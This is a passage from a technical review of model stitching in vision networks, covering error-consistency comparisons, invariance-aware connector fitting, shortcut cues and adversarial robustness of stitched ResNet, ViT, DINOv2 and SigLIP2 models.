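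*Model Alignment Search* (2025) reports that a connector can also use directions in the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. That work trains the connector to reproduce the sender's outputs instead of the receiver's. This is suitable for testing whether the sender's behaviour survives the transfer, but a test of compatibility with the receiver's late layers should use the receiver's outputs as the reference.

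The depth of the cut also affects which mistakes to expect. At an early cut, most of the stitched network comes from the receiver, so one would expect it to make more of the receiver's mistakes, and at a late cut more of the sender's. Making the sender's mistakes at a late cut is therefore not by itself a sign of compensation.

A good sender should also correct some of the receiver's mistakes. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, early layers trained on more images improved a receiver trained on fewer, and strict error matching would penalise that improvement. Suppose a receiver makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 images. A stitched network that corrects 500 of them and adds none has a $\kappa$ of only 0.64. A network that corrects 320 and adds 320 new ones has the same $\kappa$, although it is no more accurate than the receiver. Reporting corrected and new mistakes separately distinguishes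 the two cases.

### Error counts for large vision models

Mai and colleagues published something close to a three-way comparison for DINOv2 and SigLIP2. They joined the models after layer 22 of 24 and tested them on 1,612 satellite images from fMoW and 5,300 images of moths and butterflies from iNaturalist. However, they compared each stitched network with the two *self-stitched* models, not with the unstitched sender and receiver. They left out images that all three networks got right or all three got wrong, and sorted the rest as follows:

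| Self-stitched models that were right | Stitched network | fMoW, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | fMoW, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | iNaturalist, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | iNaturalist, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's only | right (preserved) | 116 | 116 | 138 | 331 |
| Receiver's only | right (preserved) | 78 | 77 | 292 | 127 |
| Neither | right (rescued) | 47 | 54 | 75 | 80 |
| Both | wrong (disrupted) | 40 | 52 | 68 | 49 |
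| Sender's only | wrong (disrupted) | 33 | 48 | 53 | 77 |
| Receiver's only | wrong (disrupted) | 86 | 72 | 116 | 64 |

On fMoW, exactly one of the two self-stitched models was right on 313 images. The SigLIP2-to-DINOv2 network matched its sender's self-stitch in being right or wrong on 202 of them (65%), and the reverse stitch matched its own sender's on 188 (60%). On iNaturalist, DINOv2 was the stronger model, with a self-stitch accuracy of 91.2% compared with 87.3% for SigLIP2. Exactly one self-stitched model was right on 599 images there, and both stitched networks matched DINOv2 on most of them, 58% when DINOv2 was the receiver and 66% when it was the sender. Which model is the sender therefore seems to matter on both datasets, in addition to which model is stronger.

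These counts show only whether a prediction was right. If the stitched network and one self-stitched model were both wrong, they may still have predicted different classes.

The counts are also sufficient to calculate $\kappa$:

| Stitched network | $\kappa$ with sender's self-stitch | $\kappa$ with receiver's self-stitch | $\kappa$ between the two self-stitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
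| fMoW, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| iNaturalist, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| iNaturalist, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

On fMoW, the stitched networks share barely more errors with the receiver's self-stitch than the two self-stitches share with each other. So the receiver's late layers have little visible effect on which images the network gets wrong, which is plausible because only two of those layers remain. The effect is larger on iNaturalist, especially when DINOv2 is the receiver.

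None of these values measures how well the stitched network preserves the receiver's original mistakes. On fMoW, $\kappa$ would be a poor measure of that anyway, because the gap in accuracy limits how high it can go. DINOv2 has 46.7% accuracy before stitching and the network stitched into it has 72.2%, so their $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.50.

### Fused knowledge or a connector that learned the task

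Mai and colleagues interpret their counts as evidence that stitching fuses the knowledge of the two models. Preserved and rescued predictions outnumber disrupted ones by 241 to 159 and 247 to 172 on fMoW, and by wider margins on iNaturalist.

That majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because a third network that is usually right will often agree with whichever of two others is correct. On the 313 fMoW images where only one of the two self-stitches was right, the SigLIP2-to-DINOv2 network was right on 194 (62%). DINOv2's self-stitch, which contains no SigLIP2 layers, did almost as well on the 198 images where either SigLIP2's self-stitch or the stitched network was right but not both, getting 118 (60%) right. The rescued images on fMoW also only slightly outnumber the images that both self-stitches got right and the stitched network got wrong, by 47 to 40 in one stitching direction and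 54 to 52 in the other.

The gain in accuracy over the self-stitches is better evidence for fusion, because task learning in the connector cannot explain all of it. The stitched networks are more accurate than their *sender's* self-stitch, which receives the same early features. The receiver's last two layers therefore seem to contribute to the gain, unless the connector was easier to train in front of them.

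Mai and colleagues also limited how much the connector could learn about the task. They trained connectors on 1.1 million general images to reproduce the receiver's final features, without fMoW labels, and then fitted a linear classifier for fMoW. DINOv2 into SigLIP2 scored 53.8% and the reverse scored 50.0%, close to the results with connectors trained on fMoW images. The connectors evidently carried useful information without learning the satellite task. But SigLIP2 alone scored 53.5%, so neither stitched network clearly improved on the better parent. The gains over the self-stitches came from connectors that had also been trained on labels.

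Fusion and task learning can happen together. A connector may learn a new way to predict the labels and use information from the sender that the receiver lacked. The stitched network would then classify better and combine knowledge from both networks, but the connector would not be translating the sender's features into the receiver's representation. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) proposes a more direct form of fusion, which averages the stitched features with the receiver's original ones at the joining layer. The input then passes through both networks' early layers, whereas an ordinary stitched network uses only the sender's.

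### The error pattern that would favour compensation

The most suspicious mistakes are on inputs that both unstitched parents classify correctly, particularly if neither parent usually confuses the wrong class with the right one. These mistakes are hard to explain by missing information in the sender or a known weakness of the receiver. Poor fitting could explain them, but that is less likely if a second training run of the receiver, stitched in the same way at the same cut, produces clearly fewer.

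A changed confusion pattern would be further evidence that the connector is compensating instead of translating faithfully. If the receiver's late layers often confuse cats with dogs, a faithful translation should preserve much of that tendency. A compensating connector may replace it with confusions between classes that lie close together in the sender's activations. A researcher could compare the stitched network's confusion table with the receiver's and with that of a linear classifier trained on the sender's activations. A much closer match to the linear classifier would suggest that the connector was mainly passing on class labels. The test works best at early and middle cuts, because just before the final classifier even a good stitch can behave like a linear classifier on the sender's features.

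No published stitching study appears to have measured this full pattern. Mai and colleagues come closest, but they used self-stitched references and did not report the wrong classes. Smith and colleagues had cases with known answers, but they reported accuracy and the rank of the activations (roughly, how many independent directions they span), not which inputs the networks got wrong. Athanasiadis and colleagues mention error consistency as a related measure of functional similarity, but they score their stitched networks by agreement probability.

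## Refitting the connector on inputs the sender cannot tell apart

Measuring agreement did not expose the colour sender because colour and shape always went together in the test images. Athanasiadis and colleagues address this by replacing each image used to fit the connector with an artificial one that produces almost the same activations in the sender, but that the receiver may process quite differently. If the receiver uses information that the sender ignores, the new images give the connector misleading targets, and the stitched network stops matching the receiver on ordinary images.

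They call the method invariance-aware stitching. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's activations the same.

### Forward and backward compatibility

Ordinary stitching tests forward compatibility, which means that the receiver's late layers can use the sender's activations after a simple map. Backward compatibility concerns the inputs that lead to those activations. It means that when two inputs give the same activations in the sender, the receiver also processes them alike. ("Backward" refers to going back from activations to inputs and has nothing to do with backpropagation.) In its strictest form, the condition is

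$$f_{\leq i}(x) = f_{\leq i}(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g_{\leq j}(x) = g_{\leq j}(x') \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

If this holds, the receiver's activations depend on the input only through the sender's activations, so $g_{\leq j}(x) = \varphi(f_{\leq i}(x))$ for some function $\varphi$. Forward compatibility also requires that a simple connector $T$ can replace $\varphi$.

A connector that reproduced the receiver's activations for every possible input would also guarantee backward compatibility. But researchers fit and test connectors on natural images, a tiny part of the possible inputs, so a pair of networks can pass the ordinary test and still fail the backward condition. Athanasiadis and colleagues require both kinds of compatibility. Their version is looser than the formula, because "alike" can mean alike in activations or in outputs, depending on the fitting objective.

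### Building the new training set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a training image $x$ through the sender and record the activations at the joining layer.
2. Start a new input $x'$ from random noise, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to reduce the relative distance
$$\frac{\lVert f_{\leq i}(x') - f_{\leq i}(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\leq i}(x)\rVert}.$$
3. After 200 adjustments, put $x'$ in the training set in place of $x$ and give it the label of $x$.
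4. Do the same for every training image, then fit the connector on the new set. The targets are the receiver's responses to $x'$, which means $g(x')$ for soft-label fitting and $g_{\leq j}(x')$ for direct matching.
5. Test the stitched network on ordinary held-out images, scoring its agreement probability with the receiver (the overlap of their output probabilities).

The term for $x$ and $x'$, "identically represented inputs", comes from *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022). In practice, their representations match closely but not exactly.

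The method takes a lot of computation because every sender and every cut needs its own set of images. Adjusting each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images 200 times takes 10 million image passes per cut. Training one of the original networks for 200 epochs took the same number of passes, but through the whole network.

Athanasiadis and colleagues start both the ordinary and the refitted connector from the same least-squares solution, computed on 500 ordinary images. The refitted connector therefore starts out fitted to ordinary images, and training on the new targets has to move it away from that fit before agreement can fall. They also turn off data augmentation (random crops and flips) when refitting, because a flipped $x'$ may no longer match the sender's activations for $x$. Turning it off for ordinary stitching too made little difference. Ordinary fitting also lets the running averages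 in the networks' normalisation layers adapt, while refitting keeps them fixed. The augmentation control does not test the effect of this difference, so it is fairer to compare refitted senders with one another as well as with their ordinary scores.

### Why the targets conflict

Suppose that every cat picture contains a red pixel and every dog picture a blue one. The sender's activations depend only on the pixel's colour, while the receiver goes by the animal. To match the sender's activations for a cat picture, an optimised input needs a red pixel, and everything else can stay noise. The receiver's probabilities in this example are invented:

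| Inputs | Sender's activations | Receiver's probability of "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cat pictures | red | 0.9 and 0.9 | cat |
| The noise images that replace them | red | 0.8 and 0.2 | cat |
| Two dog pictures | blue | 0.1 and 0.1 | dog |
| The noise images that replace them | blue | 0.7 and 0.3 | dog |

The connector receives the same activations for both red noise images, so the stitched network must give them the same output. Under soft-label fitting, the best single output is the average of their two targets, 0.5. The targets for the blue noise images also average 0.5. The refitted network therefore gives every ordinary picture a 50% chance of being a cat. Its agreement probability with the receiver is about 0.61, no better than a constant guess. A connector fitted on the original pictures would learn to give 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, and its agreement probability would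 be 1.

Hard-label fitting would not reveal the problem. Both red noise images still have the label "cat", so the connector learns that red means cat, just as it would from the real pictures. In general, the stitched network's output depends on the input only through the sender's activations. If $f_{\leq i}(x') = f_{\leq i}(x)$, then $h(x') = h(x)$ for any connector, and the hard-label loss is the same on both training sets. Only objectives that use the receiver's responses can reveal a conflict. These include soft-label fitting, direct matching and functional latent alignment, which matches activations from the joining layer up to the classifier.

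The receiver's responses to the noise need not conflict. If a receiver with ten classes labelled all the noise images "frog", the refitted network would classify every ordinary picture as a frog and agree with the receiver on about a tenth of a balanced test set. Conflicts can also partly cancel out, because the method detects a conflict only to the extent that it shifts the receiver's average response. With targets of 0.8 and 0.6 for the red noise images, the refitted network would output 0.7. It would still predict "cat", with an agreement probability of 0.80 on cat pictures.

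### One receiver and four senders

In the main experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four ResNet-18 senders into a single ResNet-18 receiver trained on CIFAR-10. In order of increasing expected difference, the senders were:

- the receiver itself;
- a second training run of the receiver, with a new random initialisation;
- a network trained without labels by SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image, followed by a classifier trained with labels;
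- a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour indicated the class.

The results are averages over three initialisations. The ordinary receiver does about equally well with and without the pixels. The last sender's connector was always fitted and tested with the pixels present.

All four senders had high agreement in the deep layers after ordinary fitting, but refitting gave them different levels of agreement under all three objectives that use the receiver's responses. Agreement for the pixel sender quickly fell to chance, and the decline became steeper from each sender to the next, in the order listed. Soft-label fitting and functional latent alignment gave similar scores, and direct matching consistently gave lower ones.

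It makes sense that the cut's depth matters. An early layer has discarded little of the image, so an input with the same activations must look much like the original, and the receiver should respond similarly to both. Deeper layers discard more, so the optimised input can differ in ways that affect the receiver. The SimCLR sender's training included random recolouring, so it probably learned to ignore colour changes that still affect the receiver. This could explain why the fall is steeper for the SimCLR sender than for the second training run.

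The pixel sender resembles the colour sender of Smith and colleagues, whose other cases show some limits of refitting. Refitting can't be applied to clustered noise, because without a sender there is no input to optimise. For the network stitched to itself with shifted labels, refitting should correctly show that the two representations are identical, because its targets come from the receiver instead of the labels. But refitting trains a new connector, so it tests the pair of networks and would reveal nothing about the original connector.

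### Checks and other architectures

A drop in agreement would be meaningless if the optimisation had failed and $x'$ did not match $x$ in the sender. Hard-label fitting checks this because it should give the same result on both training sets if the match is good. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, hard-label connectors fitted on optimised inputs behaved much like ordinary ones.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched networks to themselves with mismatched inputs, giving the sender the original image and the receiver its optimised counterpart, or the other way round. Direct matching gave nearly perfect agreement in all cases. With hard labels, the two arrangements gave almost the same results on CIFAR-10 but clearly diverged on ImageNet-100, a set of larger images in 100 classes, from the early or middle layers onwards. They argue that this drift cannot explain their main results, because agreement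 after refitting mostly fell steadily with depth. But it could still have added to a decline that had another cause, so the CIFAR-10 results are more reliable.

Both checks involve only the network the inputs were made for, so the inputs would pass no matter how unusual they were for a different receiver.

The main pattern also appeared with VGG-16 and the small vision transformer ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, and with ResNet-18 and the larger ViT-Base on ImageNet-100. Agreement after refitting fell more sharply for senders that the researchers expected to be less similar. Functional latent alignment gave the highest agreement in convolutional networks, and soft-label fitting gave the highest in transformers. But soft-label fitting fails even the identity stitch on ViT-Base, so the other two objectives are safer there.

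### Shared invariances in ordinary networks

A researcher can also check whether the receiver responds alike to $x$ and $x'$ without fitting a connector. Nanda and colleagues did this with STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations). It applies CKA, the measure of geometric similarity, to a single network's activations for two sets of inputs:

$$\text{STIR}(g \mid f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \text{CKA}\big(g(X),\, g(X')\big).$$

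$f$ and $g$ are the two networks up to the layers being compared, $X$ is a batch of images, and each of the $k$ batches $X'$ contains inputs optimised so that their representations in $f$ match those of $X$. Swapping $f$ and $g$ can change the score, because $g$ may be invariant to everything $f$ is invariant to without the reverse being true.

A low score should be interpreted cautiously, because even networks that differ only in their random initialisation can get one. Nanda and colleagues compared the second-to-last layers of two such ResNet-18 networks. Ordinary CKA on CIFAR-10 images was 0.967, which suggests nearly identical representations, but STIR was only 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. On the optimised inputs, the networks predicted the same class 52% of the time in one direction and 35% in the other. For two networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, STIR was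 about 0.94.

Neuroscientists use a similar technique to compare neural networks with people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated images from noise to match a network's activations for a natural image. They call these images model metamers, after metameric colours, which look the same to people but consist of different light. They made metamers from ten networks trained to recognise objects and asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. People did well with metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has invariances of its own, beyond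 those its task requires.

One objection to refitting is that the optimised inputs are unlike those the receiver was trained on. A receiver trained on photographs may respond erratically to noise, even if it uses the same cues in photographs as the sender does. For example, the sender may preserve the information that a photograph shows a cat, but a noise pattern that the receiver cannot classify can produce the same activations in the sender. Agreement would then fall after refitting, just as it would if the sender had discarded that information.

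Stitching the receiver to itself does not answer this objection, because $x'$ is then built to make the receiver respond almost exactly as it does to $x$. The second training run is a better control, since its optimised inputs are also foreign to the receiver. The pixel sender falls more steeply than this control, which is better evidence of different cues than its fall to chance alone.

Whether disagreement on noise should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. There is good reason to include unusual inputs when testing whether two networks compute the same function, but they may not matter to someone who wants to replace one network's early layers with another's and will only process photographs.

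### Which inputs the optimisation finds

A sender can map infinitely many inputs to the same activations. Refitting uses just one of them for each training image, and the choice affects the result. When Nanda and colleagues searched for inputs that matched in one network but differed as much as possible in the other, STIR fell below 0.09 for the two ordinary ResNet-18s. It was also close to 0 for the attack-resistant pair, so such worst-case inputs are of little use for ranking networks.

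The optimisation loss can also favour more natural inputs. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues showed people an optimised image and asked whether it looked more like the original or the noise it started from. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, people chose the original only 0.17% of the time. Adding a penalty for fine-grained noise could make optimised images look more like the originals. The conclusions depended heavily on the loss and little on the starting noise. The researchers recommend optimising without such a penalty because the penalty restricts the search to images that make the network look more humanlike.

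There is a case for trying both unrestricted and smoother inputs in stitching. If agreement collapses with unrestricted inputs but recovers with smoother ones, the two networks may differ mainly in their responses to noise. Even unrestricted gradient descent finds only some of the image changes that a network ignores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that metamers made by gradient descent were much closer to the original images, at every layer, than images found by a gradient-free search.

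### The assumption of one best connector

Athanasiadis and colleagues assume that ordinary fitting finds the unique best connector for the test images, so they treat a drop in agreement as a violation of backward compatibility. If several connectors fit the ordinary training images equally well but behave differently on test images, refitting might produce a worse one even though the targets do not conflict. Starting both connectors from the same solution reduces but does not remove this risk. Repeating each fit from several starting points would show how much of the drop could come from the choice of connector.

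Finding the best connector for the optimised inputs is also a problem. The match between $x$ and $x'$ is only approximate, and the relative distance depends mostly on the sender's largest activations. A mismatch that is small by this measure could still erase a weak signal that an ordinary connector would amplify and pass on to the receiver. The mismatched-input check might not catch this, because a network stitched to itself does not need to amplify anything.

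Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that without an "oracle", an independent standard for similarity, they cannot say which version of stitching is most faithful. They know that the receiver is identical to itself, and they built the pixel sender to rely on a different cue. They rely on intuition to order the two senders in between. A SimCLR network should differ more from the receiver than a second training run does, but nobody knows by how much, so the experiment cannot establish whether the intermediate scores are correct. The evidence is limited to image classifiers.

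### Why shared invariances are not enough

Even if low scores are hard to interpret, STIR and metamers can't fully replace the connector, because networks can share invariances without having interchangeable representations. For example, a "sender" that passes on the raw pixels never gives two different images the same representation, so the backward condition holds for every receiver. The function $\varphi$ exists, but it is the receiver's entire early half, which no affine connector could replace. Feather and colleagues likewise note that a model that copied its input would pass their test, so passing alone "reveals little".

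A receiver that gives the same output for every input is the opposite extreme. Nanda and colleagues point out that such a network has every invariance that any other network has. A connector could also match the receiver's outputs perfectly, so the problem would show up in accuracy but not in agreement.

Trained networks can also share invariances while making different predictions. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared ImageNet networks trained to resist increasingly strong adversarial attacks. As resistance increased, the networks agreed more on images optimised to match one network's activations, but less on ordinary images. The researchers traced the disagreement to the final classifiers. New linear classifiers trained on the features of the most resistant networks generally agreed with each other more than the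 original networks did.

This is good evidence that shared invariances do not guarantee matching outputs. It is weaker evidence that the representations were incompatible, because differences between the networks' classifiers could also cause disagreement. A stitched network avoids this problem by using the receiver's own classifier. Testing whether the receiver can use the sender's features still requires a connector. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that CKA computed on optimised inputs could differ considerably from agreement after refitting, so a measure of shared invariances cannot simply replace the stitching test.

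## Testing on altered cues, attacks and new data

Refitting trains a new connector, so it doesn't test the original one. A more direct approach is to keep the original connector and change the test images. If the connector relies on a regularity in its fitting data, such as a background colour that always accompanies a class, the stitched network should fail on images without that regularity. A connector that translates the sender's representation should keep working on any images that both the sender and the receiver can handle.

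Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. For example, the network that researchers stitched to itself with shifted labels calls every 7 an 8, and it should also call a slightly blurred 7 an 8 as long as the sender still recognises the digit. The compensation would still work on the blurred digits, and only a comparison with the receiver's own predictions would reveal it.

### Cues that neither network has seen

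In the refitting experiment with coloured pixels, the sender had learned to classify by the pixels. Athanasiadis and colleagues also ran a version in which neither network had been trained with the pixels. They included the pixels only when fitting and testing the connector, so if the stitched network uses them, the connector must have learned to do so.

The score for this is excess agreement:

$$\text{excess agreement} = A_{\text{matching}} - A_{\text{permuted}}.$$

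$A$ is the average agreement probability between the stitched network and the receiver. For the first term, the test images carry the same class-coded pixels as the fitting images. For the second, the researchers permute the pixels across classes, so a cat picture might carry the pixel that marked dogs in the fitting images. Both sets of test images contain added pixels, so the difference measures the effect of which class the pixels indicate, not the effect of adding them.

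Suppose the receiver is 95% accurate and ignores the pixels, while the stitched network uses only the pixels, and both are always certain of their answers. With matching pixels, the stitched network is always right and agrees with the receiver on 95% of images. If every class then gets another class's pixel, the stitched network is always wrong, so it can agree with the receiver only where the receiver is also wrong, on at most 5% of images, and the excess agreement is at least 90 points. An exact copy of the receiver scores 0 because it agrees on every image in both sets. But a network that gives the same output for every image also scores about 0, so a low excess is reassuring only if the agreement itself is high.

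The receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the sender was a ResNet-18 trained on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes at low resolution. The researchers fitted the connector on three versions of CIFAR-10:

- **Colour and position.** Each class has its own pixel pattern at its own fixed location, which makes the cue very easy to use.
- **Colour only.** The pixels still indicate the class, but their location does not.
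- **Noise.** Random pixels replace the coded ones, so there is no cue to learn.

With ordinary fitting, the connector exploited the pixels under all four objectives (hard labels, soft labels, direct matching and functional latent alignment). The effect was strongest with hard labels and weakest with direct matching. On other architectures and on larger images, the objectives that fit the connector through the output always had the same problem, and usually all four did.

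Direct matching can produce a connector that relies on a shortcut, even though it uses neither labels nor predictions. The receiver's activations for cat pictures have something in common, and the cat pictures in the fitting data also share a pixel colour. If the sender's activations preserve a trace of that colour, the trace helps to predict the receiver's activations, so a least-squares fit will use it.

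Invariance-aware fitting, which uses artificial inputs that the sender represents almost identically, largely stopped this. Excess agreement often came close to zero for the three objectives that use the receiver's responses. Hard-label fitting on the same inputs still exploited the pixels. Soft-label fitting also still depended on them, though much less than before. In ViT-Tiny, direct matching was clearly the most effective at removing this dependence.

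Some of this improvement may come from lower agreement overall, since a connector that matches the receiver poorly has little agreement to lose when the pixels change. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between reaching high agreement and avoiding unseen cues, and no objective was best at both for every architecture. They also repeated part of the experiment with two training runs of the same CIFAR-10 network. In this case, the connector relied on the pixels much less even after ordinary fitting, probably because the sender already supplied most of what the receiver needed. Invariance-aware fitting reduced this reliance further.

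### When colour and digit conflict

Smith and colleagues stitched a colour sender into a digit receiver. A simple test based on the same idea is to run the stitched network on their Digit images, whose background colours are random. With ten equally likely colours, colour and digit conflict in about nine images out of ten.

No one appears to have published measurements of this stitch on conflicting images, so the following predictions are inferred. The receiver is 97.8% accurate on matching images and should do about as well on conflicting ones, because it was trained on random backgrounds.

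| What the stitched network follows | Agreement with the receiver, matching images | Predicted agreement, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, as the receiver does | about 98% or more | about 98% or more |
| Colour alone | about 98% | at most about 2% |

A network that follows colour can agree with the receiver on a conflicting image only if the receiver misclassifies the digit as the one that the colour used to indicate. Agreement under the two possibilities is almost the same on matching images but differs by about 96 points on conflicting ones. On the whole Digit set, where a tenth of the images still match, the colour-following network would agree with the receiver on about 10% to 12% of images.

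The real result could lie anywhere between these extremes. If the sender still passes on shape information, the connector might use both cues, and images with conflicting cues would show how much weight each one has. The sender is more likely to have discarded shape at later cuts, so a result close to the colour-only prediction is more likely there.

A useful control is the digit network stitched to itself, with its connector also fitted on matching images. The connector may have improved accuracy partly by picking up traces of colour. If so, agreement would fall on conflicting images even though the two representations are identical. The connector would be the cause, because the unstitched network handles conflicting images well. A low score with the colour sender would be good evidence that the stitched network does not use shape as the receiver does, but it would be partly due to the sender,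 which was trained to ignore digits.

The test is of little use for the clustered noise or for the colour patches, which contain no second cue that could conflict with colour.

### Attacks on the stitched network

Researchers can also test a network on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. To find an adversarial example, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's loss and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

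In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched ordinary networks to networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. Their main experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range.

| Network | Plain accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
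| Ordinary network 1 | 90.67% | 0% |
| Ordinary network 2 | 93.66% | 0% |
| Robust network 1 | 84.59% | 56.66% |
| Robust network 2 | 80.24% | 52.07% |

To save time, the paper used a reduced version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Each of the two robust networks scores about one point lower under the full version, so the robust accuracies are slightly too high.

An attack tests different things depending on which network it targets. Balogh and Jelasity attacked the stitched network itself, following the loss back through the receiver's late layers, the connector and the sender's early layers. This measures the stitched network's weaknesses, but every network then faces different altered images. Attacking the receiver and giving the same images to both networks would test whether they share weaknesses. However, those images exploit the receiver's early layers, which the stitched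 network lacks, so it may resist them even if its connector translates ordinary images well.

Balogh and Jelasity first fitted connectors on the true labels of unaltered images. Every combination looked compatible at every cut when judged by plain accuracy. But robust accuracy showed that robustness disappeared after the first few layers when the sender was ordinary, and survived at the last cuts when the sender was robust and the receiver was ordinary.

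Two robust networks also lost their robustness when the cut was in the first half. The same thing happened when the researchers stitched a robust network to itself, so the loss doesn't necessarily mean that the two networks' early representations are incompatible. In the self-stitching test, plain accuracy rose above the original network's at almost every cut, while robust accuracy fell, often sharply. The results were similar when the connector started as the identity map, which by itself leaves the network unchanged.

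This self-stitch is a rare case on natural images where the answer is known. The representations are identical, so the loss of robustness must come from the connector, which learned to classify unaltered images better but made the network less resistant to attacks. Plain accuracy made the stitch look like an improvement. The attack revealed that the connector had changed how the network works, but a researcher who took the loss of robustness as evidence that the representations were incompatible would have been wrong.

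### Fitting the connector for robustness

To give robust representations a fair chance, Balogh and Jelasity also fitted connectors on attacked images:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(h(x),y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(h(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any value, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The weight $\alpha$ sets the proportion of attacked images, either half or all of them. The outcome depended on the pair and the position of the cut:

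| Sender → receiver | Early cuts | Late cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | plain and robust accuracy both survive | both survive |
| Ordinary → robust | some robustness survives at the first few cuts | robustness disappears |
| Robust → ordinary | poor match | the sender's robustness survives |
| Ordinary → ordinary | poor match | almost no robustness, but plain accuracy returns with $\alpha = 0.5$ |

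A small positive robust accuracy can be misleading. When the researchers fitted connectors only on attacked images, some of the poorly matched networks put most images into a single class. On a balanced test set with ten classes, a network that always gives the same answer is 10% accurate, and no attack can lower that figure. The problem can be detected by checking plain accuracy or the share of images assigned to the most frequently predicted class.

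The failures in the middle of the network are fairly strong evidence that ordinary and robust representations differ there. The connector was trained for robust accuracy and still could not achieve it, even though the same kind of map succeeded between two robust networks. In their later comparison of fitting objectives, Balogh and Jelasity also argue that fitting on labels can provide evidence of a *lack* of similarity, even though its successes are unreliable evidence of similarity.

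The success at the last cuts is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that late activations already form clusters by class, which makes them easy to match in any network. To test this, they stitched CIFAR-10 networks to networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes. When they fitted the connector on the CIFAR-10 task, the last layers of the SVHN receiver could replace those of the CIFAR-10 sender with little loss of accuracy, although they had learned to distinguish digits, not animals and vehicles. The clustering that lets noise pass the accuracy test may therefore also let a stitched network keep its sender's robustness.

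### Differences that ordinary stitching missed

Athanasiadis and colleagues returned to the same question in 2026, using two ordinary and two robust ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They fitted and tested each connector on either unaltered or attacked images only, again computing the attacks against the stitched network. They measured agreement probability with the receiver instead of accuracy.

After ordinary fitting with direct matching or functional latent alignment, agreement changed smoothly with depth for every pair of networks and both kinds of image, as if all were compatible. Soft-label fitting failed when the receiver was an ordinary network and the connector was fitted on attacked images.

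The smooth results on attacked images are consistent with the robustness losses in the 2023 experiments, because one score measures agreement with the receiver and the other measures accuracy under attack. If an attack makes both the stitched network and the receiver call a cat a dog, they agree, but the image counts as a failure for robust accuracy. An ordinary receiver has almost no robustness, so a faithful copy of it should have almost none either.

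Invariance-aware fitting revealed differences between robust and ordinary networks, even on unaltered images. Pairs of robust networks consistently had the highest agreement. The main results also held for VGG-16 and two vision transformers, and on larger images in 100 classes.

Athanasiadis and colleagues take this as evidence that robust networks converge on a shared representation. Klabunde and colleagues had criticised earlier evidence for such convergence because it relied on representational similarity, particularly CKA, with too little attention to predictions. Measuring agreement between a stitched network and its receiver partly addresses this criticism because it compares their predictions.

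Adversarial training could also raise agreement after refitting even if the two networks use different features on photographs. It reduces the invariances peculiar to individual networks, so other networks may process the artificial inputs built for a robust sender more like natural images. A robust receiver may also respond less erratically to unusual inputs in general.

### Separating the connector from its parents

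The robustness experiments show why a stitched network needs to be compared with both its sender and its receiver. A stitched network with an ordinary sender may be easy to attack because the sender's early layers amplify small changes to the image. In that case, we shouldn't expect any connector to restore the receiver's robustness. When a robust sender feeds the last layers of an ordinary receiver, the stitched network is more robust than the receiver. That extra robustness comes from the sender, so it isn't evidence that the connector preserved the receiver's behaviour.

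When a stitched network is less robust than both whole parents, comparing it with each parent stitched to itself in the same way can help identify the cause. If it is no less robust than these self-stitches, the fitting procedure probably caused the loss. If it is much less robust than both, a mismatch between the two representations becomes more likely. In the 2023 experiments, the two robust networks lost robustness after ordinary fitting much as the self-stitches did, and kept it after fitting on attacked images. The fitting procedure was therefore the probable cause of their loss.

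### Connectors fitted on other images

The tests so far remove a cue or add an attack. Another option is to fit the connector on one image collection and test it on a completely different one, where accidental regularities in the first are unlikely to help.

Mai and colleagues did this with the DINOv2 and SigLIP2 connectors they fitted on general images, and compared them with connectors fitted on each test task's own images. In both cases, they trained a new linear classifier for each task.

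| Sender → receiver | fMoW, connector fitted on fMoW | fMoW, general images | iNaturalist, connector fitted on iNaturalist | iNaturalist, general images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 54.7% | 53.8% | 77.3% | 77.45% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 50.8% | 50.0% | 75.5% | 77.7% |

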